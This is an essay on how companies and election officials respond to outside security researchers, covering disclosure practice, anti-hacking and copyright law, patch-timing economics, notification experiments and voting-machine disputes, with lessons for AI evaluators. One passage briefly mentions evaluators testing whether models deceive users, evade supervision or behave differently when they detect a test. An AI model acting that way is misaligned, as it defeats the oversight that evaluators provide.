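# How Institutions Respond to Outside Security Critics, and What That Predicts for AI Evaluators

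## What outside security critics do and how institutions can answer them

In May 2026 Microsoft publicly rebuked a researcher known as Nightmare Eclipse, who had published several unpatched Windows flaws along with code to exploit them. Its statement mentioned the company's Digital Crimes Unit and possible cooperation with law enforcement. According to *Research Threats*, disclose.io's register of such incidents, some security researchers read this as a threat, and Microsoft then explained that it did not intend to take legal action solely over legitimate research. Constantin (2026) reported another release in June, in *The researcher Microsoft threatened just dropped a seventh Windows zero-day*, and Kovacs (2026) reported one more in September, in *Nightmare Eclipse Drops New Microsoft Defender Exploit After Revealing Identity*. By then the researcher had come forward as Abdelhamid Naceri,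 a former Microsoft employee.

Outside security researchers look for faults in systems that somebody else built or runs. They have found serious ones in voting machines, medical implants, cars and transport cards. Some owners thanked them and made repairs, others ignored them, and a few went to the police. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, now have outside testers too. The history of security research is the longest record available for guessing how these companies will treat their testers.

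### Finding a flaw and telling people about it

CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* defines a vulnerability, roughly, as a flaw in software or hardware that lets an attacker do something the system should not allow. CERT/CC is the centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has brokered reports of flaws since 1988. An exploit is the code or procedure that uses the flaw, and a proof of concept is an example that shows the attack works. A "zero-day" is a flaw that becomes known before the owner has a repair ready. Red-teaming is broader: the tester plays the attacker against a whole system, sometimes including its buildings and staff, and reports what failed. In AI, the term now covers almost any deliberate attempt to make a model misbehave. All of this work aims to produce adversarial findings, which come from trying to make a system fail and show that it is weaker or more dangerous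 than its owner says.

Someone who finds a flaw has to decide whom to tell and when. A private report with no deadline is easiest on the system's owner, who then controls the timing. But if the owner doesn't fix the flaw, the public may never hear of it.

Full disclosure is the opposite course. The researcher publishes everything at once, usually with a proof of concept, and gives the vendor less than a day's warning or none. Its defenders argue that customers deserve to know what they have bought and can then press the vendor to act. The drawback is that attackers can read the same post.

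Coordinated disclosure lies between the two. The researcher tells the owner privately, they agree on a date, and they publish once the flaw is fixed or the deadline passes, often holding back the attack code. CERT/CC notes that if they cannot agree, the case may still end in full disclosure. That possibility gives the owner a reason to negotiate seriously. CERT/CC regards coordination as the best balance of the competing interests. Microsoft has long advocated it, so its complaint that Nightmare Eclipse had bypassed the process was at least consistent with its past position.

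How long the owner should get to fix a flaw is a harder question. A web company can often repair one for most customers quickly. The maker of an embedded device may have to replace the device, as CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) points out. But *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its American, Japanese, Dutch and British partners, warns that a long embargo does not necessarily reduce risk, because criminals may find the same flaw independently. It also warns that an embargo with many participants is more likely to leak.

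### The legal tools an institution holds

The main American anti-hacking statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (U.S. Code, *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 1030*). It covers anyone who intentionally "accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds authorized access" and thereby obtains information from a protected computer. Protected computers include nearly any machine that affects interstate or foreign commerce, even if it is abroad, and the definition expressly names voting systems. A first offence under this clause carries up to a year in prison, or up to five years if the offender acted for financial gain or to further another crime or civil wrong, or if the information was worth more than $5,000.

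Private parties can also sue under the Act, most simply by showing losses of $5,000 within a year. "Loss" includes the cost of responding to an intrusion and assessing damage, so what an institution spends investigating a harmless test may count toward the $5,000, although some courts have recently counted only technical harm. The same subsection bars suits for negligent design of hardware or software, so customers cannot use the Act to sue a vendor over a badly designed product, even though the vendor can use it to sue a researcher.

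Almost everything turns on authorization. Park and Albert (2024), in *A Researcher’s Guide to Some Legal Risks of Security Research*, explain that people who test only devices they own generally do not violate the Act, whereas testing someone else's machine without permission may. A researcher who buys a second-hand voting machine and takes it apart at home is thus in a far better position than one who probes a live election website. (The Supreme Court narrowed the Act in 2021, and since 2022 the Justice Department has advised its prosecutors not to charge good-faith research.)

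Researchers can break the law by examining the software on a device they own. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which Congress passed in 1998 to give copyright holders more protection, makes it unlawful to circumvent a technological measure that controls access to a copyrighted work (Federal Register, 2024). If a manufacturer encrypts the copyrighted software in a pacemaker, a researcher who breaks the encryption to read it violates the section, even if they never infringe the copyright. Most courts do not accept fair use as a defence. The Librarian of Congress can grant three-year exemptions, one of which covers good-faith security research on lawfully acquired devices.

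Contracts give institutions a weaker but much more common way to act against critics. Licence terms often forbid reverse engineering, which means taking a product apart to work out how it functions. Park and Albert consider such clauses generally enforceable, but damages for a minor breach would usually be small, and a company is more likely to close the researcher's account than to sue. Courts are more willing to enforce non-disclosure agreements, which people enter into deliberately, than terms nobody negotiated.

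Trade-secret law is mostly a risk for people with inside information, because reverse engineering is not normally misappropriation unless it breaks an agreement. Defamation law applies to false statements of fact that damage a reputation, so truth is a complete defence. A company suing over security findings would probably also have to show that the researcher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

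Park and Albert stress that institutions seldom go through with a lawsuit, because suing is expensive and looks bad. Some sue expecting to lose, to deter the next researcher. Far more often, institutions send a cease-and-desist letter, which has no special legal force, although some courts have treated one, together with contract terms, as a sign that further access was unauthorized. In the two lawyers' experience, organisations with mature security programmes threaten researchers less because they understand that threats reduce future reports, while large organisations without security expertise are more likely to send a letter.

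An institution can also give up the threat of legal action by offering a safe harbor, a promise in a policy or law not to punish good-faith research within stated limits. CISA and its partners offer sample wording in which a company authorizes such research and promises not to take legal action over it. A bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for flaws reported under the owner's rules, is not the same as a safe harbor, because without one the company can still sue the people whose reports it invited. When researchers doubt that they are protected, some drop projects or withhold their results, which is called the chilling effect.

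### Six answers

An institution can answer an adversarial finding in six ways. The examples come from an older copy of *Research Threats*, except the Columbus example, which comes from the current one.

| Answer | What the institution does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Credited repair | Fixes the flaw and names the finder | In October 2021 Apple credited Denis Tokarev for a flaw in its phone software |
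| Commissioned review | Pays for an examination of its own | Iowa's Supreme Court hired the firm Coalfire to test its premises, though as routine and not in reply to a critic |
| Delayed or silent repair | Fixes the flaw late, or without telling anyone | Apple had closed Tokarev's flaw that July without mentioning it |
| Dismissal | Denies that the flaw exists or matters | Talkspace, a therapy service, denied in 2020 that people could sign up free with other companies' coupon codes |
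| Restriction of access or publication | Shuts the tester out, or keeps the finding from the public | In 2021 a conference dropped a talk on attacking Xerox printers an hour beforehand, citing "pending legal action" |
| Legal threat or action | Sends a lawyer's letter, calls the police or sues | Columbus, Ohio, sued Connor Goodwolf in 2024 after Goodwolf told a news station what stolen city data contained |

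Silent repair closes the hole only for customers who install the update, and customers are much less likely to install it if they don't know it closes a hole.

The same institution can answer critics in different ways. Apple appears in the table twice over one flaw, and in the same month as the credit it also had the code-sharing site GitHub take down a copy of its internal documentation that Tokarev had posted. The CDU, a German political party, pressed charges in 2021 against Lilith Wittmann, who had found security problems in its campaign app, then withdrew them after a public outcry and apologised. CERT/CC compares novice vendors' reactions to their first reports with the stages of grief, from denial and anger through bargaining to acceptance. Some of these vendors are small or new, while others have deep engineering experience, often in safety, but have only recently connected their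 products to a network.

Institutions can also turn hostile because they misread a critic in an understandable way. Four students in Malta wrote to FreeHour, a timetabling app, about flaws they had found. They gave it 90 days before disclosure and asked whether they might qualify for a bounty. A security team would consider this an ordinary email. FreeHour says it saw a request for payment, changes to its app and an ultimatum, and that its legal advisers told it to report a potential threat to the police. The police raided the students' homes. The company later said it was willing to work with the students, but by then it no longer controlled the case, which is a good reason to treat calling the police as a much more serious response than a rude reply.

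### Invited and uninvited testers

Most of the people in these cases were uninvited researchers, who test a system without a contract or permission from its owner. An invited evaluator tests on terms negotiated with the owner. An embedded evaluator works inside an AI developer, with access to internal systems and staff. Bug bounties make the distinction between uninvited and invited testing somewhat less clear, since they are standing invitations to strangers.

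An invitation removes most of the danger under the anti-hacking statute, provided it comes from someone entitled to give it. Coalfire's two testers in Iowa had a contract with the state's court system, but a county sheriff still arrested them on burglary charges, which were dropped four months later. The larger drawback of an invitation is the contract terms that come with it. The evaluator usually signs a confidentiality agreement, the kind of contract courts enforce most readily, and learns things that trade-secret law protects. The agreement may also give the developer a redaction right, the power to remove information from the evaluator's report before publication. The developer can also decline to invite the evaluator again.

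Invitations matter more in AI because developers usually control access to the system. Anyone can buy a used car and test it in a garage, but the leading commercial models mostly run on their developers' own computers. An uninvited researcher has to use an account the developer can close, and no outsider can test an unreleased model without permission. Park and Albert therefore treat research through a model's programming interface mainly as a matter of contract law.

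AI evaluators also look for more than security flaws. They run ordinary security tests, such as trying to talk a model out of its safeguards. But they also test for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can give real help to someone making a biological weapon or breaking into a power company's network, and for tendencies to misbehave, such as deceiving its users or evading supervision when it has a reason to. A security flaw is a departure from what the owner intended, and there is little left to dispute once someone has demonstrated it. A dangerous capability, however, may be the product working as designed. The finding also depends on how hard the evaluator tried to draw the capability out, so a negative result may only mean that the evaluator didn't try hard enough. Tendencies are harder still to establish, because a model may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested.

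Repair is correspondingly less well defined. The developer may add safeguards, retrain the model or delay its release, but each of these costs more than a typical patch and leaves room for dispute about whether it worked. Sometimes there is no obvious party to notify. CERT/CC published a notice that every classifier trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network step by step to reduce its errors, is vulnerable to inputs crafted to fool it. It could not say who should fix this, because the inventors of the method had deployed nothing and the people who had deployed it were hard to identify.

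### What the evidence can show

Economic models predict what an owner would gain by repairing or resisting, and measurements of repair times can test some of those predictions, though mostly for ordinary software. Case records show the order of events and the reasons each side gave, which statistics do not, but only for disputes that left documents. Surveys can identify research that people abandoned out of fear, but they rely on whoever chose to answer. Changes in the law allow before-and-after comparisons, although other things changed in the same years. Direct observation of AI developers provides the most relevant evidence, but also the least. It covers a handful of companies over a few years, and those companies control much of the information.

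Publicised disputes need careful interpretation, because hostile responses attract more news coverage than quiet repairs. The *Research Threats* register, which lists only threats, held 75 incidents in July 2026. By contrast, Defense Daily's *CISA Estimates Millions Of Dollars Saved Due To Cyber Vulnerability Disclosure Program* describes a platform through which outsiders report flaws to US civilian agencies. The platform produced more than 1,300 valid reports in two years, few of which are widely known, and the agencies had dealt with 85 per cent of them.

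The distortion can be very large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that institutions answer 5 per cent of reports with hostility, and that 80 per cent of the hostile answers become public but only 2 per cent of the others do. Out of 1,000 reports, the public would hear of 40 hostile answers and 19 friendly or indifferent ones. About two-thirds of the public answers would be hostile, more than thirteen times the true rate.

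The register's compilers also openly take the researchers' side (one entry calls people at FreeHour "imbeciles"), and they list the Microsoft episode as a confirmed threat even though the company disputes that reading. But some hostile responses never become public because the researcher got a letter, gave in and told nobody. The register is therefore good evidence of the forms hostility takes, but not of how common it is. Accounts from invited AI evaluators may well understate hostility instead, because evaluators who have signed a confidentiality agreement and hope to be invited back have reason to keep quiet about how the first invitation went.

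## Why vendors repair or resist: economic models and measurements of repair

Fixing a flaw quickly costs the vendor money, while most of the harm from fixing it slowly falls on the vendor's customers. This mismatch can explain a lot of delay without assuming that anyone at the company dislikes researchers or doesn't care about security. Economists have tested this explanation against records of real patches, and the results are less clear-cut than the theory.

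### A model of delay

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a vendor that knows about a flaw and chooses t, the number of days until it releases a patch. The vendor's own cost, C(t), falls as t grows, because a rushed patch takes engineers away from other work. Customers' losses, L(t), rise with t, because attackers have longer to use the flaw. The vendor bears only a share λ of those losses, mainly through lost sales and a worse reputation, so it minimises C(t) + λL(t). The best patch time for society minimises C(t) + L(t), so if λ is less than 1, the vendor releases the patch too late.

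A simplified example with invented numbers illustrates the gap. Let C(t) = 900/t be the vendor's cost of patching within t days and L(t) = t be customers' losses while they wait, both in thousands of dollars. A patch within one day would cost the vendor $900,000 and a patch within 30 days would cost $30,000, while customers lose $1,000 a day. The combined cost is lowest when one more day of delay saves the vendor as much as customers lose. That happens when 900/t² = 1, so the best day for society is day 30. A vendor with λ = 0.25 counts only $250 of each day's losses, so it solves 900/t² = 0.25 and patches on day 60.

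Now suppose a researcher tells the vendor that they will publish the flaw on day 45, and suppose publication would quadruple customers' daily losses by informing attackers. After day 45, each day of delay would cost the vendor $1,000 in its share of those losses and save it only about $440. Before day 45, delay still saves the vendor more than it loses. The vendor therefore repairs the flaw on day 45, and customers avoid the quadrupled losses.

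The same arithmetic works for other publication dates (amounts in thousands of dollars):

| Researcher publishes | Vendor repairs | Cost of repair | Customers' losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Day 60 | 15 | 60 | 75 |
| Day 45 | Day 45 | 20 | 45 | 65 |
| Day 30 | Day 30 | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Day 20 | Day 30 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| Day 0 | Day 30 | 30 | 120 | 150 |

This vendor will not repair before day 30, whatever the publication date, because repairing sooner would cost it more than even the enlarged losses. Publishing at once therefore halves the wait for a patch but doubles the total cost. This supports both the argument for full disclosure, that publication makes vendors repair sooner, and the vendors' objection that it can leave customers worse off.

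Publication also works badly on a vendor that bears little of its customers' losses. With λ = 0.05, the vendor would wait until about day 134 to repair the flaw without a deadline. A day-45 deadline brings the repair forward to about day 67, still three weeks after attackers have read the details, and the total cost rises slightly, from about $141,000 to $147,000. Within the model, a researcher facing such a vendor has no good option, and someone else, such as a regulator, a large customer or a court, would have to raise λ.

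In the 2008 paper, a public body such as CERT/CC sets the publication date, and Arora, Telang and Xu conclude that it should usually shorten the vendor's protected period to get a faster patch. They also find that a longer period does not always produce a better patch, although vendors usually object that a short deadline produces a bad one. Work-arounds, steps customers can take before a patch exists, make early publication more attractive, but the customers who can't use them suffer more of the attacks.

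The model leaves out threats, since its vendor can only choose when to patch, but the example gives a rough estimate of what preventing publication is worth. Counting its repair cost and its quarter of customers' losses, the vendor pays $30,000 if nobody publishes, $31,250 if the researcher publishes on day 45 and $45,000 if they publish on day 20. Preventing publication would save it $1,250 in the day-45 case and $15,000 in the day-20 case. A lawyer's letter might easily cost an amount between the two, so sending one could save the vendor money only in the day-20 case. If real vendors reason at all like this, generous deadlines should provoke fewer threats, whether or not vendors find them polite.

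### Whether publication speeds up patches

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) provide the most direct test in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*. They combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a site where researchers published flaws, and compared how long vendors took to patch before and after public disclosure. Disclosure made vendors that had not yet patched a flaw nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. In an earlier version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (2006), they put the increase at 137 per cent and estimated that instant disclosure brought patches forward by almost 29 days.

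Open-source vendors, whose code anyone can read, patched faster than closed-source vendors, and vendors patched severe flaws faster than mild ones. They were slower to patch flaws that had not come through CERT/CC. The 2006 version suggests that CERT/CC had better channels of communication with vendors and gave them useful analysis of the flaws. More generally, outside critics may get repairs through a trusted intermediary that they would not get by sending the same report as strangers.

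However, these data were observational, and flaws were not published at random. *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a post on the blog Shape of Code, reanalyzes data that the economists had shared. The file has 2,242 records from 2001 to 2003, of which 2,081 end in a patch. In the raw figures, publicly disclosed flaws waited longer for a patch than private ones, the opposite of the expected result. The blog's explanation is that researchers tended to report the most dangerous flaws privately, and vendors fixed dangerous flaws first.

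To allow for severity, Shape of Code fitted a Cox model, a standard way to estimate how different factors change the chance of an event over time. The post concludes that private reports took about 35 per cent longer to produce a patch, or 63 per cent in an updated version, but it seems to interpret its coefficients backwards. In a Cox model of patching, a positive coefficient means a higher daily chance of a patch, and so a shorter wait. The coefficient for open-source vendors, which patch faster, is also positive. Read correctly, the first model implies that privately reported flaws of average severity had about 2.8 times the daily chance of a patch that public ones had in 2001, 1.4 times in 2002 and only 0.7 times in 2003. The model also fits weakly. It is a reason not to rely on the exact size of the effect Arora and colleagues found, but it doesn't refute them, because they had richer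 records and got consistent results from a second dataset.

Comparing published and unpublished flaws can also miss much of what the threat of publication achieves, though how much is unclear. In the worked example, the vendor facing a day-45 deadline repairs its flaw just in time, so the records would show a quick repair with no prior publication. A statistician would credit private reporting for that repair, even though the deadline caused it.

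Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues (2012), in *Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities*, applied a similar survival analysis to records from the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's cybersecurity agency and vendors' sites. Vendors were faster to patch flaws that exposed or corrupted data than flaws that only took a service offline, and they reacted faster under legislative pressure. The effect of legislation is roughly what the model predicts if laws increase the share of customers' losses that vendors bear.

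Stock prices offer a way to estimate that share. Telang and Wattal (2007), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on Firm Stock Price*, collected 147 announcements of flaws from newspapers and bodies such as CERT/CC. Their event study compared each vendor's stock return around an announcement with the return predicted from the wider market. Vendors lost about 0.6 per cent of their value on average. The loss was larger when the flaw was severe, the vendor was small, its market was competitive or no patch was ready.

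For a company worth $10 billion, a 0.6 per cent loss is $60 million, far more than most patches cost. The prospect of this loss seems to give vendors a good reason to have the repair ready by the day of publication. It also gives them a reason to prevent publication, and an event study can't show which reason a given company acted on. The estimate covers only a short period around each announcement, so it doesn't show whether the loss lasted. It also doesn't apply to a county election office or a transport authority, because they have no shares.

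### What happens when someone simply tells the owner

Other researchers have run randomised experiments in which they scan the internet for machines with a known flaw, warn a random selection of the operators and see who fixes it. Random selection removes the problem of researchers choosing which flaws to publish. But the recipients usually run someone else's software and a fix is already known, so the experiments measure how well a private report works under very favourable conditions.

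Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, software that many websites use to encrypt their traffic. It let attackers read parts of a server's memory, which could include its secret keys. Despite enormous publicity in April 2014, 3 per cent of the million most popular websites were still vulnerable two months later, according to Durumeric and colleagues (2014), cited in *Snail Mail Beats Email Any Day* (2021).

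Three weeks after the announcement, Durumeric and colleagues randomly split the contacts responsible for about 150,000 vulnerable machines into two groups. They emailed one group on 28 April and the other on 7 May. Just before the second mailing, 39.5 per cent of the first group had patched at least one machine, against 26.8 per cent of the second. The email therefore increased the patching rate by almost half. The second group caught up after it was emailed, and both levelled off at around 57 per cent within a couple of weeks. These figures include contacts who patched only some of their machines, so the share who patched all of them must have been lower.

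Of the 2,308 contacts in the first mailing, only 59 sent a reply clearly written by a person. Fifty-four of these were positive and two were negative, both questioning whether the scan was legal. By contrast, every entry in the registers of threats is hostile. But the replies aren't a fair estimate of how institutions treat critics, because the researchers weren't accusing the recipients of building a bad product and didn't say they would name anybody.

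Silence was a poor guide to whether recipients had patched. More than three-quarters of the contacts never replied, yet 59 per cent of those had patched something after three weeks. Seventeen of the people who replied positively also filled in a survey, and all of them had already known about Heartbleed. The most common explanations for the remaining vulnerable machines were that respondents didn't control them directly or that their own scans had missed them.

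Later experiments found smaller gains with less famous flaws. Li, Durumeric and colleagues (2016), in *You've Got Vulnerability*, notified thousands of parties about problems that included industrial control systems exposed to the internet. Writing directly to a network's listed contact, with the details in the message itself, worked best. It significantly increased repairs, but most contacts still did nothing, those who acted often fixed only part of the problem, and repeat messages didn't help.

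Much of the difficulty is getting anyone to read the warning. For *Hey, You Have a Problem* (2016), Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues sent 35,832 reports about vulnerable websites, of which only 2,064 reached a reader. Those readers fixed the problem about 40 per cent of the time, but after a month attackers could still exploit 74.5 per cent of the sites. *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (2025) says reliable contacts are getting harder for researchers to find because there are more flaws and more affected parties.

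Two years later, Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues, in *Didn't You Hear Me?*, tried to find out where the warnings failed. They divided more than 20,000 websites into a control group and six groups that received different kinds of email. Some sites had accidentally exposed a Git repository, a store of source code and its history that can contain passwords. Others ran outdated versions of WordPress, a system for publishing websites. After six weeks, operators had fixed about 24 per cent of the notified Git sites, compared with 13 per cent of those in the control group. For WordPress sites, the figures were about 17 and 14 per cent, and only one of the six kinds of email made a statistically significant difference.

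Emails with a friendlier opening message or a cryptographic signature proving who had sent them did no better than plain ones. In the first mailing, 85 per cent of messages bounced when sent to "security@" addresses, the standard place to report such problems. Gmail's spam filter probably stopped many others. Among the Git operators whose emails let the researchers see when they were opened, at least 32 per cent opened the message, but only about a quarter of those looked at the full report.

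Operators of Git sites who read the report fixed the flaw at least 72 per cent of the time, whichever email they had received, compared with only about 36 per cent for WordPress sites. Reading the report may not have caused the repairs, since operators who open reports are probably more careful to begin with. Stock and colleagues found some sign of this among the WordPress sites. Where operators read the report and fixed the flaw, the site's content had last changed 60 days earlier on average, compared with 115 days where they read it and left the flaw alone.

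Stock and colleagues also wrote to 360 operators who had seen the WordPress report and done nothing. Only 15 answered. Six thought the repair unnecessary, for instance because they planned to stop using WordPress, and three didn't know about the original message. Others weren't responsible for the site's content or feared that an update would break other features, and one had forgotten. Fifteen people aren't a representative sample, but none of these operators appeared to be trying to suppress bad news. The researchers point out that leaving a flaw alone can be the right decision once an operator has weighed the trade-offs.

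Forcing customers to fix a security problem works somewhat better than only telling them about it. Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019), in *Tell Me You Fixed It*, worked with an internet provider that could quarantine customers with vulnerable devices, restricting their connection until they dealt with the problem. The problem was fixed by 87 per cent of quarantined customers, compared with 76 per cent of those who only received an email. But more than half of the customers in the control group, who heard nothing, also stopped being vulnerable, partly because many of the devices were only online some of the time. Without that group, the researchers would have greatly overestimated the effect of both methods.

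### When repairers can't keep up

The model treats each flaw separately, as if engineers were always available at some price, but many vendors don't have them available. Much widely used software depends on a few maintainers, the people who look after an open-source project, often as volunteers. They may fall behind even if they want to repair every flaw.

Suppose a team can repair five flaws a week and receives four, so it keeps up. If better tools double the number of reports to eight, the backlog grows by three a week. After 22 weeks it contains 66 flaws, and a new report waits about 92 days for its turn, just beyond the 90 days that the students in Malta gave FreeHour. The wait grows even though the team is as cooperative as before. A threat to publish may move one flaw to the front of the queue, but then the others wait longer. Some of the faster patching that economists measured for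 published flaws may therefore have delayed repairs to unpublished ones, in which case disclosure changed the order of repairs more than the amount of repair.

AI has made this a practical concern. In April 2026 the frontier developer Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations a model with strong hacking abilities to help them secure their software. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws its models have found. In a critical review, the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026). Only about 4 per cent of the total had a recorded fix.

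That figure probably understates the share that maintainers will eventually repair, because some reports were presumably recent and a ledger can lag behind the actual fixes. Maintainers may also decide that some of the flaws don't matter. But the gap is so large that reluctance seems unlikely to explain most of it. These maintainers generally have no share price to protect and no legal department, and the critic is a rich company whose reports they would find hard to ignore. More likely, the gap is large because finding flaws has become easier much faster than repairing them has.

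Worthless reports use up the same people's time. Someone has to read a plausible report before rejecting it, and AI can write plausible reports about flaws that don't exist. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended its bug bounty in January 2026 because it received so many such reports. Curl still accepted reports of flaws, so it wasn't shutting out its critics, though it might look that way from outside. It only stopped paying for reports, which removed the reward for sending worthless ones but also took it away from honest researchers.

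Publicity can help when an owner is unwilling to make a repair, but an overloaded team needs money, engineers or reports that come with a tested patch. A slow repair looks much the same in either case, and the studies of patch times mostly lack data on how many people the vendor had available. An institution can also exploit this ambiguity by blaming a staff shortage that it does not intend to fix.

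### When repair is expensive

Nearly all of this evidence concerns ordinary software, where a repair is possible and fairly easy. The operators in the notification experiments mostly had to install an update or change a setting. If most of them still did nothing, a report alone is unlikely to lead to a repair that requires recalling a device or withdrawing a product.

Suppose that, in the earlier example, the product will be in use for another 300 days and any repair costs an extra $50,000 because it removes a feature that customers pay for. If nobody publishes, the cheapest repair costs the vendor $80,000, including its share of customers' losses, while leaving the flaw alone costs it $75,000. The vendor therefore never repairs the flaw, although a repair on the best day would gain society $190,000. Publication on day 45 would raise the vendor's cost of leaving the flaw alone to about $266,000,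 so it would make the repair, at a cost of $81,250. Silencing the researcher is now worth $6,250 to the vendor, five times as much as when the repair was cheap. Expensive repairs thus increase both the value of publication to the public and the vendor's incentive to resist.

Frontier developers will probably often be in this position, because retraining or delaying a model is expensive. For some dangerous capabilities, nobody may know a complete repair. The cost C(t) might then hardly fall with time, so a longer deadline would help little. None of the studies above measured repairs of that kind. They recorded whether and when a patch appeared, so a vendor that threatened the researcher but patched promptly would count as a success in all of them.

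## Case records: election officials and voting-machine vendors in the United States

Case records can show threats against critics, which patch dates cannot. The records on American voting machines are unusually full because lawsuits and open-records laws have made much of the correspondence public. The cases usually involve both a private vendor, which writes the software, and a state or county, which buys the machines and decides whether to install updates. A flaw can therefore remain on the machines for years after the vendor has fixed it.

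### Diebold and California

In 2003 Bev Harris, an independent researcher, found the source code of a Diebold touchscreen voting machine online. Tadayoshi Kohno and colleagues analysed it and reported major security problems, as Grotto and Narayan recount in *Hacking Elections*. One flaw let a voter forge the smartcard that activates the machine and vote repeatedly. Diebold dismissed the study, arguing that the researchers had looked at old code and ignored the safeguards of a real polling place. Maryland, which was buying the machines, commissioned a review from the contractor SAIC. SAIC found that the state's procedures weakened some attacks but the system was still at high risk of compromise. Maryland ordered changes and kept the machines.

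Diebold made legal threats only over a leak of its internal emails. Later in 2003, students at Swarthmore College and others posted thousands of these emails online, some of which discussed faults in the company's machines. Diebold sent copyright notices to the internet providers that hosted them. A provider that promptly removes material after such a notice is protected from liability, so a notice can get a document taken down before a judge has reviewed it. Online Policy Group, a non-profit provider, and two of the students sued Diebold. In *OPG v. Diebold* (2004), a federal judge held that Diebold plainly could not use copyright to suppress emails about technical problems with voting machines, and that the company had knowingly misrepresented its claim. Diebold, which had already withdrawn its threats, paid $125,000 in damages and legal fees.

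The machines changed much less. In 2006 Edward Felten, Ariel Feldman and J. Alex Halderman at Princeton obtained a Diebold machine from a source they did not name. They picked its lock in ten seconds and installed software in under a minute that altered both votes and the logs that might have exposed the change. The software could also spread from machine to machine. Diebold again replied that the researchers had used outdated software and ignored the security seals.

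In 2007, California's secretary of state, Debra Bowen, hired university researchers to attack the state's voting systems. Her Top-to-Bottom Review found serious flaws in all the systems it covered, including ways to infect the Diebold models with vote-stealing software. Bowen withdrew approval from the Diebold machines, then allowed them back only for limited use, mainly by disabled voters. These restrictions took most of the machines out of use but did not repair them. A similar study in Ohio that year found "critical security failures" in every system the state used.

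The findings didn't embarrass Bowen, because her predecessor had approved the machines. But that can't fully explain her response. Georgia's secretaries of state from 2007 onwards had also inherited Diebold machines, and the state used them everywhere until the end of 2019 without even patching the flaws, according to Halderman, who worked on the California review.

### Sequoia and ES&S

Sequoia threatened researchers before they had found anything. In New Jersey's February 2008 primary, some of its machines printed turnout totals that did not add up, and election officials wanted Felten to examine one. In an email reproduced in Techdirt's *E-Voting Firm Threatens Ed Felten If He Reviews Its E-Voting Machine*, Sequoia told Felten that officials who sent him a machine would be breaking their agreement with the company. It also said that it had hired lawyers to stop "any non-compliant analysis"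 and would act against publication of reports on its software.

The officials dropped the plan. A judge in a separate lawsuit then ordered the state to let Andrew Appel, another Princeton computer scientist, and colleagues examine the machines. In October 2008 they reported that someone could replace the vote-counting chip in about seven minutes. New Jersey kept using the model for more than a decade. The threat delayed an examination by a few months, and the examination led to few repairs. Sequoia's concern for its trade secrets was probably genuine, but the agreement it relied on would have let the vendor decide who could check a public election.

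ES&S, the largest American vendor, responded mostly with dismissal to the 2018 Voting Village, an event at the DEF CON hacker conference where visitors take apart voting machines that the organisers have bought second-hand. Before the event, ES&S warned its customers that the hackers would certainly get into some machines, because they would have them without the locks, seals and poll workers of a real election. When senators questioned its attitude, it told them that such open events could help foreign spies. The organisers later reported that a high-speed ballot counter used in 23 states still had a network flaw that Ohio's study had described 11 years earlier. ES&S replied that it had stopped making the counter in 2008, but counties were still using it to count votes.

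Relations then seemed to improve. By September 2020, six big vendors had committed to policies for receiving reports from outsiders, and ES&S was the first to publish one. But in January 2021, ES&S's lawyers sent a cease-and-desist letter to SMART Elections, a New York group that opposed the company's ExpressVote XL machine. The lawyers said it was false and defamatory to claim that the machine "can add, delete, or change the votes on individual ballots".

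Appel defended the group in Princeton CITP's *ESS voting machine company sends threats*. The ExpressVote XL prints a ballot, shows it to the voter behind glass and then moves it past the printer again on its way to the ballot box. A hacked machine could leave out one contest and print a vote for it after the voter approves the ballot. The sentence ES&S quoted lacks the words "if hacked", which Appel's version of the claim includes. The company could fairly have asked for that correction, but it demanded a full retraction.

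ES&S had more success threatening the regulator. Vice's *Voting Machine Company Threatens Researchers for Exposing Valid Security Flaws* reports that New York's election board halted certification of the machine in May 2020 and relented after ES&S threatened to sue. The letter to SMART Elections mainly gave the group's criticism a larger audience. A vendor may therefore gain more by threatening the body that can refuse its product than by threatening the critic, and registers of threats against researchers would miss threats against regulators.

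### Voatz

Voatz makes a phone app for voting, which West Virginia offered to some voters overseas in 2018. Researchers at MIT reverse-engineered the app and reported in February 2020 that an attacker could see, block or change votes. They had examined the app on their own devices without accessing the company's servers. Before publishing, they reported the flaws to the company through CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency.

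Voatz dismissed the MIT findings, objecting that the team had used an old version of the app and had never connected it to the real servers. The following month, an audit that Voatz had paid the security firm Trail of Bits to conduct confirmed the findings, and Voatz disputed the audit too. The clearest consequence was that Voatz lost West Virginia as a customer when the state chose another system for its 2020 primary. Public evidence that Voatz fixed all of the flaws is lacking.

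Voatz had already reported a student to state authorities for what its chief executive called "unauthorized activity", and the FBI investigated. The company's bug bounty policy at the time promised no legal action against people who followed the rules. According to *Response to Voatz's Supreme Court Amicus Brief* (Cable, Langevin and colleagues, 2020), Voatz changed the policy soon after the news came out so that it no longer covered what the student had done. HackerOne, which ran the bounty, removed Voatz from its platform in March 2020, the first time it had removed a company.

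Voatz had an argument for reporting the intrusion attempt. A company running a live election can't easily tell a student from a foreign attacker, and an election official would be alarmed to learn that the company had noticed an attempt and kept quiet. But Voatz also described the MIT team's research as "unauthorized," even though the team had avoided the live system altogether.

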